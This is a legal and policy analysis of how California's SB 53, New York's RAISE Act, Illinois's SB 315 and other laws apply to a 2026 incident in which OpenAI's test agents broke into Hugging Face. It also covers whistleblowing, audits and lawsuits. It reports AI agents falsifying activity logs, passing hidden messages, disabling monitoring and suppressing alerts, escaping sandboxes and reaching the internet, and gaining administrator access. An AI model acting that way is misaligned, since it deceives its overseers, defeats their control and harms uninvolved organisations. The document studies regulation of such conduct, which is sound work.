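The deception clause is much harder to dismiss. Falsifying an activity log is a deceptive technique on any ordinary understanding, since it deceives whoever relies on the log to monitor the model. Hidden messages are more ambiguous, because concealment isn't always deception. The clause covers deception used to subvert controls, and a model can subvert controls as a means to something else. It could therefore apply even if, as OpenAI could argue, the agents were acting to get test answers and not specifically to defeat its monitoring.

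The Act's exception for evaluations is narrower than several accounts of the law suggest. KQED reported that the Act "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running", and Mission Local described all reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation. But the exception appears only in the deception clause, and it covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which must mean deceiving the developer in order to subvert its controls. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. By KQED's own account, the models "were told to hack" but not to leave the building or break into another company.

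OpenAI's best argument would be that the test did elicit the behaviour, because a hacking test run without the usual filters invites models to get around security controls. But the test was meant to show whether the models could defeat their targets' controls, not OpenAI's own. The exception is also clearly meant for tests in which developers tempt a model to deceive them to find out whether it will. Cal OES would gain little from a report each time the model did, but that reason doesn't apply to deception the developer didn't expect.

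An earlier episode at Anthropic shows where the line could become blurred. In April a researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. The model did so, and then went further by finding its own way to the wider internet. The challenge was plainly meant to elicit the escape. Whether it also covered the extra step is less clear, and a developer would have to decide that for itself. (Escaping is not necessarily deceiving, so the clause might not apply for that reason either.)

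OpenAI's best defence is the last condition in the clause, which requires that the deception occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The Act does not specify the baseline for measuring an increase, or how strong a demonstration must be. OpenAI could argue that a break-in at a technology company, by models without their normal safeguards, did not show that anyone was more likely to kill 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. Its witness at the hearing, John Lindsay, stressed that the test conditions did not represent normal use.

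On the other side, hundreds of agents had coordinated an attack that no human ordered on Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. Models that can do this might do the same to a water utility. The clause requires only an increase in risk, so waiting for deaths before deciding that the risk had gone up would make little sense. The Legislature's findings also describe incident reporting as a way for the government to respond when advanced capabilities emerge that "may pose a threat to the public", which suggests that reports are meant to give early warning.

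Based on the facts METR later published, the deception seems clear enough and the evaluation exception probably doesn't apply. A decision that OpenAI had no duty to report would therefore have to rest on the claim that the incident did not demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. A court could accept that claim, but no official has publicly made it.

### What Cal OES told the Legislature

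Jonathan Snow, who runs the homeland security division at Cal OES, told a joint hearing of two Assembly committees on AI and cybersecurity on 10 August that the state knew of the recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta through "voluntary public disclosure", not through any reporting duty (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). He called the incidents the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models compromising uninvolved parties' live systems on their own.

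Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, then asked whether Cal OES had received any reports through its new portal. Without giving a number, Snow replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic but that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53, as Bauer-Kahan had mentioned earlier.

That is a weak basis for a legal conclusion. Snow did not name the threshold. Bauer-Kahan then listed the tests as computing power, money, injury or death to 50 people, and $1 billion in damage. Snow did not correct the list, although it left out the deception clause and included a financial test that does not apply, since every frontier developer must report incidents whatever its revenue. Earlier in the hearing, Bauer-Kahan had said that a loss of control would have to threaten 50 people or $1 billion, but one actual injury would be enough.

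By 10 August, OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents had found an improvised way to communicate, but METR had not yet published its findings about the falsified logs. Snow may therefore have been answering based on facts that made the deception look less serious. The Act does not define "discovering", so if OpenAI itself learned of the falsified logs only during the investigation, it could argue that it discovered any critical safety incident then and that the 15 days started later.

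Cal OES did not revisit its position after the new findings. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the Act is not meant to make companies report "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That is surely right, since nobody would expect a report under an AI safety law if a criminal tricked an OpenAI employee into giving up a password. But it doesn't explain why an attack by the company's own models, which had falsified records of their activity, belongs in the same category.

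Lawyers who commented in public mostly accepted that the law had not applied. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had disputed OpenAI's defence in the GPT-5.3-Codex case, called the company's conduct this time "pretty nuts". However, he blamed the veto of SB 1047 and did not accuse OpenAI of failing to file a report. Goli Mahdavi, a partner at Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, told Newsweek (*California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026) that the agents had "circumvented security controls", but did not say whether this made the incident reportable.

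OpenAI has been more cautious than Cal OES. Lindsay told the committees that loss of control has both technical and legal meanings, and that anyone assessing it would consider whether a model was still pursuing its assigned objective and whether humans could contain it. He declined to give "a categorical legal or policy classification" until the company had finished its investigation. Four months later, Bauer-Kahan's office said it was unclear whether the incident had met the threshold, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

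Snow's answer does not bind a court or Attorney General Rob Bonta, who alone can seek penalties under the Act and who announced an investigation into the attack, according to Mission Local. But it would be awkward for one part of the state to punish OpenAI for not reporting an incident that another part had publicly said did not have to be reported. Other developers are likely to take Snow's answer as guidance, so it may narrow the deception clause in practice without a change to the statute.

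### Incidents at other companies

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at the company, told the hearing that it found three cases in which a model had entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told its model Claude that it had no internet access, but an outside contractor had left the connection open. Guru emphasised that Claude had not broken out of anything. Some of the organisations had names similar to those of the imaginary test targets.

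The deception clause fits these cases less well than OpenAI's. The models harmed real companies, but nothing in Guru's account suggests that they deceived Anthropic. At least one of them was also not a frontier model, so SB 53 would have encouraged but not required a report, whatever the model had done.

The voluntary disclosures were evidently incomplete. Reuters revealed in September that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May, an incident the company had not made public. KQED pointed out in July that other developers' silence did not prove they had had no incidents. By December, companies had disclosed dozens of incidents involving some loss of control, according to Lost Coast Outpost.

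Bauer-Kahan concluded at the hearing that the companies' voluntary accounts would probably be more useful to the state than anything they would have to file under SB 53. She was probably right about OpenAI, whose disclosures led to a detailed outside investigation, while a statutory report could have been a paragraph long. But the German incident suggests that companies are not always willing to give a voluntary account.

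### The same facts in New York and Europe

New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force, but its definitions closely follow California's, so lawyers applying it to the incident would face much the same argument about deception and increased risk.

The larger difference is in the deadlines. CSIS contrasts New York's 72 hours with the tiered deadlines of California and the EU Code of Practice. If OpenAI had discovered a reportable incident on 20 July, it would have had until 4 August to tell California but only until 23 July to tell New York. New York's 72 hours can also start earlier, once a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. The irregular behaviour that OpenAI noticed in May might not have been enough to support such a belief, but the company would have had to assess this at the time. In California, it can more easily wait until it understands what happened.

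Reports written that quickly are less complete. A report written after three days would probably have missed the message board, the number of agents and the falsified logs, and might have described the incident as an ordinary breach. Early reports are therefore useful mainly if the state follows up on them.

New York can also settle doubts about which incidents count, because the new office in its Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements by rule. It could specify that a model's unauthorised entry into another company's systems is reportable. SB 53 lets Cal OES make rules to recognise equivalent federal reporting standards, but gives it no similar power to widen the definition of a reportable incident.

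The scope of the EU AI Act's duty to report incidents is also unclear. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that regulators should interpret the duty in light of its purpose, or similar incidents will go unreported. It cites two others from 2026: a May incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. OpenAI did not report the first, and has not said whether it reported the second to the EU's AI Office. The institute thinks the duty's unclear scope may be part of the reason.

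### Whether SB 1047 would have covered it

Senator Wiener told Mission Local in September that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". The final text of the vetoed bill partly supports him. It defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including through a model acting on its own without a user's request or a critical failure of the developer's controls. The definition did not require that anyone be injured or that the model deceive anyone. Developers would have had 72 hours to report.

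OpenAI's agents easily fit both descriptions. The state would still have had to show that the incident increased the risk of a critical harm, and a similar question makes SB 53's deception clause uncertain. Wiener is probably right that SB 1047 would have applied, but OpenAI would have had an argument that it didn't.

Whether the bill would have prevented the attack is a separate question. Calvin thinks it could have started work on mandatory audits and required companies to take extra measures against loss of control. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that it would have moved state policy forward by about two years. Governor Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Wiener, who also wrote SB 53, had told KQED in July that he still considered it strong.

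### Proposals to widen the duty

On 21 August, OpenAI became the first major AI company to ask California to make SB 53 stricter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of attacks by AI agents.

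According to The Next Web, OpenAI proposed to define reportable incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face attack, which had already embarrassed the company, without any need to argue about whether it involved deception or 50 deaths. It might not cover a model that escaped without threatening another organisation's confidential information. OpenAI had disclosed such a case in July, in which an unreleased model left its closed environment and posted to the software site GitHub.

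Calvin welcomed the specific request, because policymakers still find it novel that a model can be dangerous before its release, but he found OpenAI's professed support for SB 53 "a little funny" given how it behaved at the time. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, raised a commercial objection in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Monitoring costs money, and Kimura thought the rules could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he accepted that they might also be necessary. OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier that early-stage companies often cannot absorb compliance costs. The objection has some force because incident reporting, unlike the safety framework, already applies to frontier developers of every size, but limiting the monitoring duty to large developers would largely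 address it.

The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and the definition had not changed by December. On 7 December Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1, the ASSURE Act. Two of SB 53's original sponsors, the Secure AI Project and Encode, also back it. The bill would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents, and let a state agency shut models down in an emergency.

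The lower threshold alone would not have made the Hugging Face attack reportable as harm from a catastrophic risk, because nobody was injured. It could have a greater effect on the deception clause, because the state would only have to show an increased risk of one death or serious injury, which is far easier to infer from models that can break into other companies' systems. The express duty to disclose losses of control would matter most, if the bill defines "loss of control". The lower threshold would also affect what companies must cover in their frameworks and risk summaries, since that depends on the definition of catastrophic risk.

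At the August hearing, Guru also asked whether the computing threshold for a frontier model is now too high, since less capable models can do damage too. Wiener also supports amending the law, and wants to require more companies to write safety plans and report incidents. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had defended SB 1047, endorsed the new bill, assuming legislators would fix its technical problems (Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*), and wrote that it "brings SB 53 closer to what it should have been". Newsom still calls the 2024 veto "the right decision at the time", but his administration has recommended baseline safety standards and a way to shut models down, which both resemble parts of the bill he rejected. AB 1 cannot move until the Legislature returns in January, when Newsom's term ends, so his successor would decide whether to sign it.

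## How a breach would come to light

A duty to follow a safety plan or report an incident has little force if outsiders cannot tell when a company breaks it. At the August 2026 hearing on the OpenAI incident, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said "it's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," according to Mission Local.

Anyone can check a company's website for a framework, so the remark goes too far if taken literally. It is much harder to find out whether the company follows its framework or has told the state everything it must. Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted that, without a systematic check, California would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions, and might enforce the Act only in "fairly egregious cases".

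### What employees can report

The people best placed to notice a breach work for the company, but SB 53's whistleblower section covers only some of them. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* limits the definition to an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That surely includes a researcher who tests models for dangerous capabilities, but probably not an engineer who trains the models or a publicist who notices a false claim in a press release.

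According to FindLaw's copy of the Act, a covered employee is protected only if they have reasonable cause to believe that their report discloses a violation of the Act or a danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection doesn't cover reports to the press or, oddly, to Cal OES, so an employee who told Cal OES about a concealed incident might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

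SB 53 gives covered employees strong protection against retaliation. Suppose a company dismisses a safety researcher two weeks after the researcher told the attorney general about a skipped test. The researcher need only show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can award legal fees to an employee who wins. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), a covered employee can also sue for an injunction. When deciding whether to grant a temporary injunction, the court must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other employees from speaking up, and the injunction stays in force during an appeal. Covered employees can therefore enforce this part of SB 53 without waiting for the attorney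 general.

Large developers must run an internal reporting channel, which has a lower bar. A covered employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it and may stay anonymous, although on a small team, a report about one particular test may reveal who wrote it. The company gives directors and officers quarterly updates on these reports, but it can withhold an update from anyone the report accuses. Once directors have read that the company is ignoring its framework, the company would find it harder to argue that it acted in good faith when it publicly said it was complying.

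Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, objected that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted. Contractors most clearly lost protection. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the amended section would not protect outside auditors or red-teamers. An outside tester who learns that a company ignored a dangerous result may have signed a confidentiality agreement, and SB 53's ban on contracts that silence whistleblowers applies only to covered employees.

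The criticism has less force for other employees. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of law, and SB 53 expressly preserves that right for employees outside its own definition. Because a large developer that breaks its framework now violates SB 53, an engineer who learns that the company skipped a test its framework requires can report it under the general law. But if a model seems able to help build a biological weapon and the company has kept all its promises and broken no law, SB 53 protects a safety researcher who tells the attorney general, but not the engineer.

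Business groups thought the general law was enough and called the new standard too subjective because researchers often disagree about what counts as a risk. The governor's working group had already given a reason to go further, noting that a company can do something dangerous, and even break its own policy, without breaking any law. SB 53 partly solves that problem for everyone by making the framework binding, but it protects reports of lawful dangers only when they come from a small part of the workforce.

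Illinois uses the same definition of a covered employee but also lets these employees report to the state's emergency management agency. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the new law also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to prohibit retaliation for good-faith reports of violations.

A report to California's attorney general may start an investigation, but the public may never hear of it because such reports are exempt from the public records law. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must give the Legislature and the governor an annual account of these reports, limited to anonymised and aggregated information.

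### What Cal OES can learn from the summaries

SB 53 doesn't specify what the confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use must contain or how long they must be. The duty covers "any assessment" of that risk, so a company that made no assessment in a given quarter apparently has nothing to send. Cal OES could easily notice if a summary due under the company's own schedule didn't arrive, but it would have much more trouble noticing if a summary left out the worst result.

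The Act gives Cal OES few ways to find such an omission. The office must review developers' incident reports, but the Act does not require it to review the summaries. The Act also does not expressly allow the office to demand the full assessment, question the researchers who wrote it or test the model.

Even a summary that revealed a breach might never reach the attorney general, who would have to bring the case. The clause that lets Cal OES pass documents to other agencies mentions incident reports and whistleblower reports, but not these summaries. The attorney general's lawyers might count as personnel with a "specific need to know", but the phrase might cover only Cal OES's own staff. Illinois legislators mostly avoided this doubt by naming the attorney general alongside the state's emergency agency in the equivalent clause.

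There are real reasons for secrecy. The business groups that opposed SB 53 thought even confidential quarterly reports were unnecessary, and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain them. The working group had distinguished general information about a model's risks, which companies can safely publish, from details of specific vulnerabilities, which need more care. Publishing a brief version of each summary would have been consistent with that distinction, but the Legislature chose to keep the summaries confidential.

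The Carnegie report by Ziosi, Singer and their co-authors relies on public bodies to verify companies' claims, but the Act gives Cal OES little power to do so. More than a year after Newsom signed the Act, the report still treats the level of detail in frameworks as something for the state to decide. Cal OES now employs one of the co-authors, but expertise helps little without access to the assessments behind the summaries.

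### Outside evaluators

SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much they involved outside evaluators, but it does not require them to use any. The disclosure still has some value because customers and journalists can ask why one company lets outsiders test its models and another doesn't.

Evaluators who need an invitation also have to accept the company's terms. After the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, not to examine how effective the company's safeguards had been or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem, and both agreed. The attorney general would need to ask much the same questions to decide whether OpenAI had broken its framework. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the researchers had done a good job, but noted that their report did not discuss OpenAI's "organizational failures".

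According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even the best outside assessments of AI companies lack features that are standard in older industries, such as independent auditors who rely extensively on non-public information. The paper reserves the word "audit" for rigorous checks based on deep and secure access to such information, so much of what companies now report as third-party evaluation would not qualify.

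### Subpoenas, reporters and careful readers

The attorney general can obtain information despite a company's terms, because California law gives the office a general power to subpoena documents and witnesses during an investigation. A subpoena could cover the assessments behind a public summary and the unredacted versions of published documents. However, the five-year retention rule covers only redacted information, so other test results and records of internal decisions may no longer exist. The attorney general also needs some reason to begin investigating.

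Requests without legal force have achieved less. Mission Local reported that members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI after the July attack, "to little avail". Attorney General Rob Bonta's investigation of the attack is therefore a better test of what the state can find out.

Reporters have already filled some gaps in disclosure, as Reuters did when it revealed the hijacking of the German website. But reporters usually need a source, and SB 53's whistleblower section does not protect employees who talk to them.

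The Midas Project made the first public allegation of a breach using OpenAI's own published documents, without any of these channels. This is the best evidence that publication alone allows some checking. But OpenAI had been fairly open about the danger level of GPT-5.3-Codex and the limits of its monitoring. Readers would have much less to find if a company wrote less or falsely reported that it had run a test. The method also doesn't work for models that are only used inside the company.

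### The audit that California dropped and Illinois adopted

A regular audit could reveal a breach without a tip, an invitation or an embarrassing admission. The California Legislature's decision to drop audits from SB 53 is hard to reconcile with the report that the bill was supposed to put into law. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the governor's working group wrote in that report that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that independent verification was necessary, citing the tobacco industry's success in misleading the public.

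Illinois did require audits, in SB 315, which passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first public reports might not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

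The auditor checks the company's compliance, not the safety of its models, and could find full compliance at a company whose framework commits it to very little. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the requirement as "safety audits of frontier AI models", which could mislead a client. The audit covers only one section of the Act, which contains the duties on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and truthful statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so Levi and colleagues' description of the audit as covering the Act's obligations is slightly too broad. The auditor would still examine the company's process for identifying incidents, because the framework must describe it, but would not have to determine whether the company had reported each one.

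Within those limits, the audit tests what outsiders can't see. The audited section includes the duty to comply with the framework, so the auditor has to examine whether the company kept its promises. In the report, the auditor must state whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to make the framework work. The lead auditor signs the report. Cooley (2026), a law firm, sees this as a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work.

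The rules on who may act as auditor are fairly strict. The auditor must have no financial ties to the company and must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Its fee cannot depend on the audit's result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor may hope to be hired again.

The auditor can see all the materials reasonably necessary for the job, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The state has less access. The emergency agency and the attorney general receive only the redacted report and can't demand the full one under this section. They could presumably try to subpoena it. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports in their possession from public records requests, which suggests that its drafters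 expected them to have the full report sometimes.

An audit might have settled part of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. The auditor would have seen OpenAI's internal test results and the reasoning of its Safety Advisory Group, and would have had to judge whether the framework required the missing safeguards. The attorney general could disagree with that judgment but would know the facts. An audit report published in Illinois could also help California's attorney general. If a company uses the same framework in both states, a deviation found by the Illinois auditor would be useful evidence in a California case.

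Levi and colleagues advise companies to consider a trial audit before 2028. This is good advice because a trial would let a company fix its weaknesses before it has to publish a report on them. It would also create a record of those weaknesses, so a cautious company would first ask its lawyers how much of the record it could keep confidential.

### Whether anyone can do the audits

Illinois's SB 315 requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have such standards, but auditors of frontier AI frameworks have no settled equivalent. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told CIO Dive that safety auditing works best when expectations are defined. SB 315 lets companies set most of those expectations in their own frameworks, so an auditor has little to measure against if the framework is vague.

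*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels, ranging from time-limited audits to continuous verification that a deceptive system could not defeat. Illinois's law does not specify how thorough its audits must be. A yearly review of documents would probably fall near the bottom of that scale.

Better standards might not be enough. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that ordinary testing can't verify some safety claims. Most tests observe only what a model does, so a model that hides a dangerous tendency whenever it is tested will produce the same results as a model without that tendency. Tests can therefore show that a capability is present, but they can't prove that a model has no hidden objective or would never deceive its developer.

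Seth and Sankarapu compare the access each law's claims would require with the access independent evaluators have, and call the difference the "audit gap". Their scale of access starts with observing a model's behaviour, then rises to reading the developer's documents, examining the model's internal workings and, at the top, working from inside the state. They give SB 53 their worst rating because they think its claims about catastrophic risk require access that outside evaluators do not have. They give the EU's rules for models with systemic risk a middle rating.

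The rating depends on reading more into SB 53 than its text says, because the Act does not require a company to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu accept that a company may satisfy a law without proving the underlying safety claim, and say that their coding involves judgement. They are also wrong that SB 53 dropped SB 1047's civil penalties, since it kept penalties but made them much smaller.

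Their argument does not show that the Illinois audits will fail, because an auditor can check whether the company ran its tests, recorded the results and obtained the approvals it had promised without access to the model's inner workings. The problem arises when a promise depends on what a model can't or won't do. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, an auditor could have confirmed that OpenAI ran its substitute tests for long-range autonomy, but not necessarily that its conclusion was right.

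Tools that examine a model's internal activity may eventually help. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which such tools caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. But if only 100 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, the tool would also flag about 1,000 honest ones, giving an auditor roughly ten false alarms for each real case. The method also needs access to the model's weights and internal activity. Illinois gives auditors access to whatever is reasonably necessary to check compliance, but a company could argue that this does not include its weights. Seth and Sankarapu recommend that developers extend the access they already voluntarily give evaluators, but don't propose requiring them to.

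California has begun to establish a profession of AI auditors without yet requiring anyone to use them. In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations to assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. According to a press release on the California Senate website, the SB 813 scheme is voluntary, takes effect on 1 January and comes under the state's Government Operations Agency. A frontier developer could use it to show that it follows SB 53, but a developer that wanted to conceal a breach could decline to take part.

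Bogen expects the two laws to be a first step towards a system with more compulsory audits. OpenAI also called them a step in the right direction, though it would prefer Congress to require independent technical assessments nationally. Auditors are unlikely to invest in the necessary expertise without clients, which weakens the case for waiting until the profession is ready, though that case has some merit. Illinois has set a date by which every large frontier developer will need an auditor.

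## Which laws are used when companies are sued

A state can sue an AI developer over safety without using a transparency law. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and the caption of its complaint names the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and public nuisance, but not SB 53. Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other groups sued five developers under the UCL alone. Both older laws let a court order a company to change its conduct, while the penalty section of SB 53 provides only for fines.

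### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office blames the attack on OpenAI's choices. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and deliberately left out safeguards that it applies to its public models. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources, while assuring the public that it tested such models under strict control and constant oversight.

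The complaint also describes a wider pattern of OpenAI losing control of its agents during testing. The company told investigators that this had happened more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). In one case, agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. The state accuses the company of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, which, if true, leaves California with few details about the incidents.

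OpenAI disputes this account. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes company spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said the company had engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office. A problem shared by other labs would not excuse a misleading statement by OpenAI, but it might help the company argue that its precautions were normal for the industry.

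California is asking for court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the danger to the public. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each UCL violation by each defendant (the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC), the return of improperly obtained money, and the surrender of any profits from the violations. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

### What the Unfair Competition Law covers

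The UCL prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and each of those adjectives supports a separate claim:

- A practice is unlawful if it breaks almost any other law. Lawyers say that the UCL "borrows" the other law.
- A practice can be unfair even if no other law forbids it. California courts disagree about the test. Some weigh the harm against the benefits, while others ask whether the practice offends a policy that the Legislature has declared.
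- A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive members of the public. The state does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that a particular person believed the statement and lost money.

The caption of California's complaint does not show whether SB 53 plays any part in the case, because a claim of unlawfulness can rest on a statute that the caption does not name. The opening paragraphs do not mention SB 53. In them, California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and of having "failed to comply with its own internal policies", without identifying the policies.

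### How a published safety statement becomes evidence

A company's safety documents can support a claim of deception even if the plaintiff does not rely on SB 53. For example, a developer might state in its safety plan that it tests dangerous models in an isolated environment and monitors them at all times. If the state obtained logs showing that the monitoring was off for two weeks, it could argue that ordinary readers would have taken the statement literally, so publishing it was likely to deceive them.

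Under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), the state would not have to show that this plan was the company's official SB 53 framework. It could equally rely on a voluntary policy, a system card or a blog post. OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a cautious compliance document separate from their voluntary policy. This separation may limit a company's exposure under SB 53, but it gives much less protection under the UCL.

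Bonta's suit seems to follow this approach. Boone reports that the complaint calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive, and contrasts them with models that cheat on tasks and try to deceive their monitors. The state also uses a later disclosure by OpenAI against it, citing the company's October report that internal agents had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

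The claim would be harder to bring under SB 53's own ban on false statements than under the UCL. A false statement that a test environment was secure might not count as a statement about catastrophic risk. SB 53 also has a good-faith exception, which the UCL lacks. In addition, the UCL can cover statements made before SB 53 took effect in 2026.

OpenAI still has several possible defences. A vague assurance that a company takes safety seriously is hard to prove false, and a promise is not deceptive merely because the company later breaks it. OpenAI could also point to documents in which it openly discussed the weaknesses of its monitoring.

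A company might also argue that a document it publishes because the law requires it is not commercial speech. But California's Supreme Court has interpreted commercial speech broadly. In 2002 it held that Nike could be sued over public statements defending the working conditions in its suppliers' factories, even though they were not conventional advertisements. Safety claims that business customers read before choosing a model seem at least as commercial as Nike's statements.

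### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is something that harms health or interferes with the use of property or public space, and affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. Typical examples are a polluted river and a blocked road. A public authority can ask a court to order whoever is responsible to abate the nuisance, meaning remove it or pay for its removal.

California courts have extended the idea to dangerous products before. In 2017 an appeals court upheld an order requiring three companies to pay to deal with lead paint in older homes, because they had promoted the paint for indoor use knowing it was hazardous. This may be why the complaint focuses so heavily on what OpenAI knew.

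The alleged nuisance is the continuing danger from OpenAI's tests. California Attorney General Bonta's office announced the suit in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), saying the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from "OpenAI's unsafe experiments". The state argues that any product or service that relies on a computer system or an internet connection could be at risk.

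That breadth helps show that many people are affected, but also makes the danger less specific. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, which is serious for those customers but far less serious than a poisoned water supply. OpenAI could answer that it has since improved its safeguards and that a court should not act on a guess about future attacks. The state's best reply is probably that there have been more than 80 losses of control, which suggests that the danger is recurring.

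Florida's Attorney General combined the same kinds of claim in a June lawsuit against OpenAI, suing under the state's law on deceptive trade practices and asking the court to abate a "dangerous public nuisance". The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* calls the nuisance claim an unusual approach that could set a precedent for regulating chatbots. But the case concerns ChatGPT's effects on its users, so it will not settle whether a company can create a nuisance by testing an unreleased model.

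### Why California may have chosen the older laws

Explaining the lawsuit in his newsletter, Bonta wrote that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety" and disregarded red flags, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). SB 53 does not forbid that in itself, so the state would need to find a promise in OpenAI's framework that the company broke. This is hard because the framework is loosely worded.

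It would also be difficult to argue that OpenAI should have reported the incident, because a Cal OES official told legislators in August that the incident did not meet the Act's threshold. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written in July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) found it unclear whether the reporting duty applied. They expected the required increase in catastrophic risk to be the hardest part to prove. METR's later findings about the falsified logs strengthened the case for deception.

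The available remedies are another reason to sue under a law other than SB 53. If Bonta's main aim is to change how OpenAI tests its models, a court order could do that directly, while an SB 53 fine would not. OpenAI has already strengthened its safeguards voluntarily, so an order might repeat some of what it has done. But OpenAI could later drop a voluntary measure, whereas ignoring a court order would put it in contempt.

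California may also have a claim that does not depend on these statutes. When Bonta approved OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, the company signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. The complaint's caption does not mention this agreement.

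### The suit against five developers

Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed a much more ambitious suit on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI's business. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the groups ask for an injunction and no money. They argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent continued harm from systems they do not fully understand, and "must be stopped".

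Much of their evidence comes from what AI companies and their leaders have said about the dangers. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. They also cite Anthropic's warning, in its stock-market filing, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. These groups argue that such warnings show the companies knew of the danger. Bonta instead relies on OpenAI's reassurances to argue that it deceived people. A lawyer who advises a developer on its next safety document therefore has to consider that both warnings and reassurances can be used against it.

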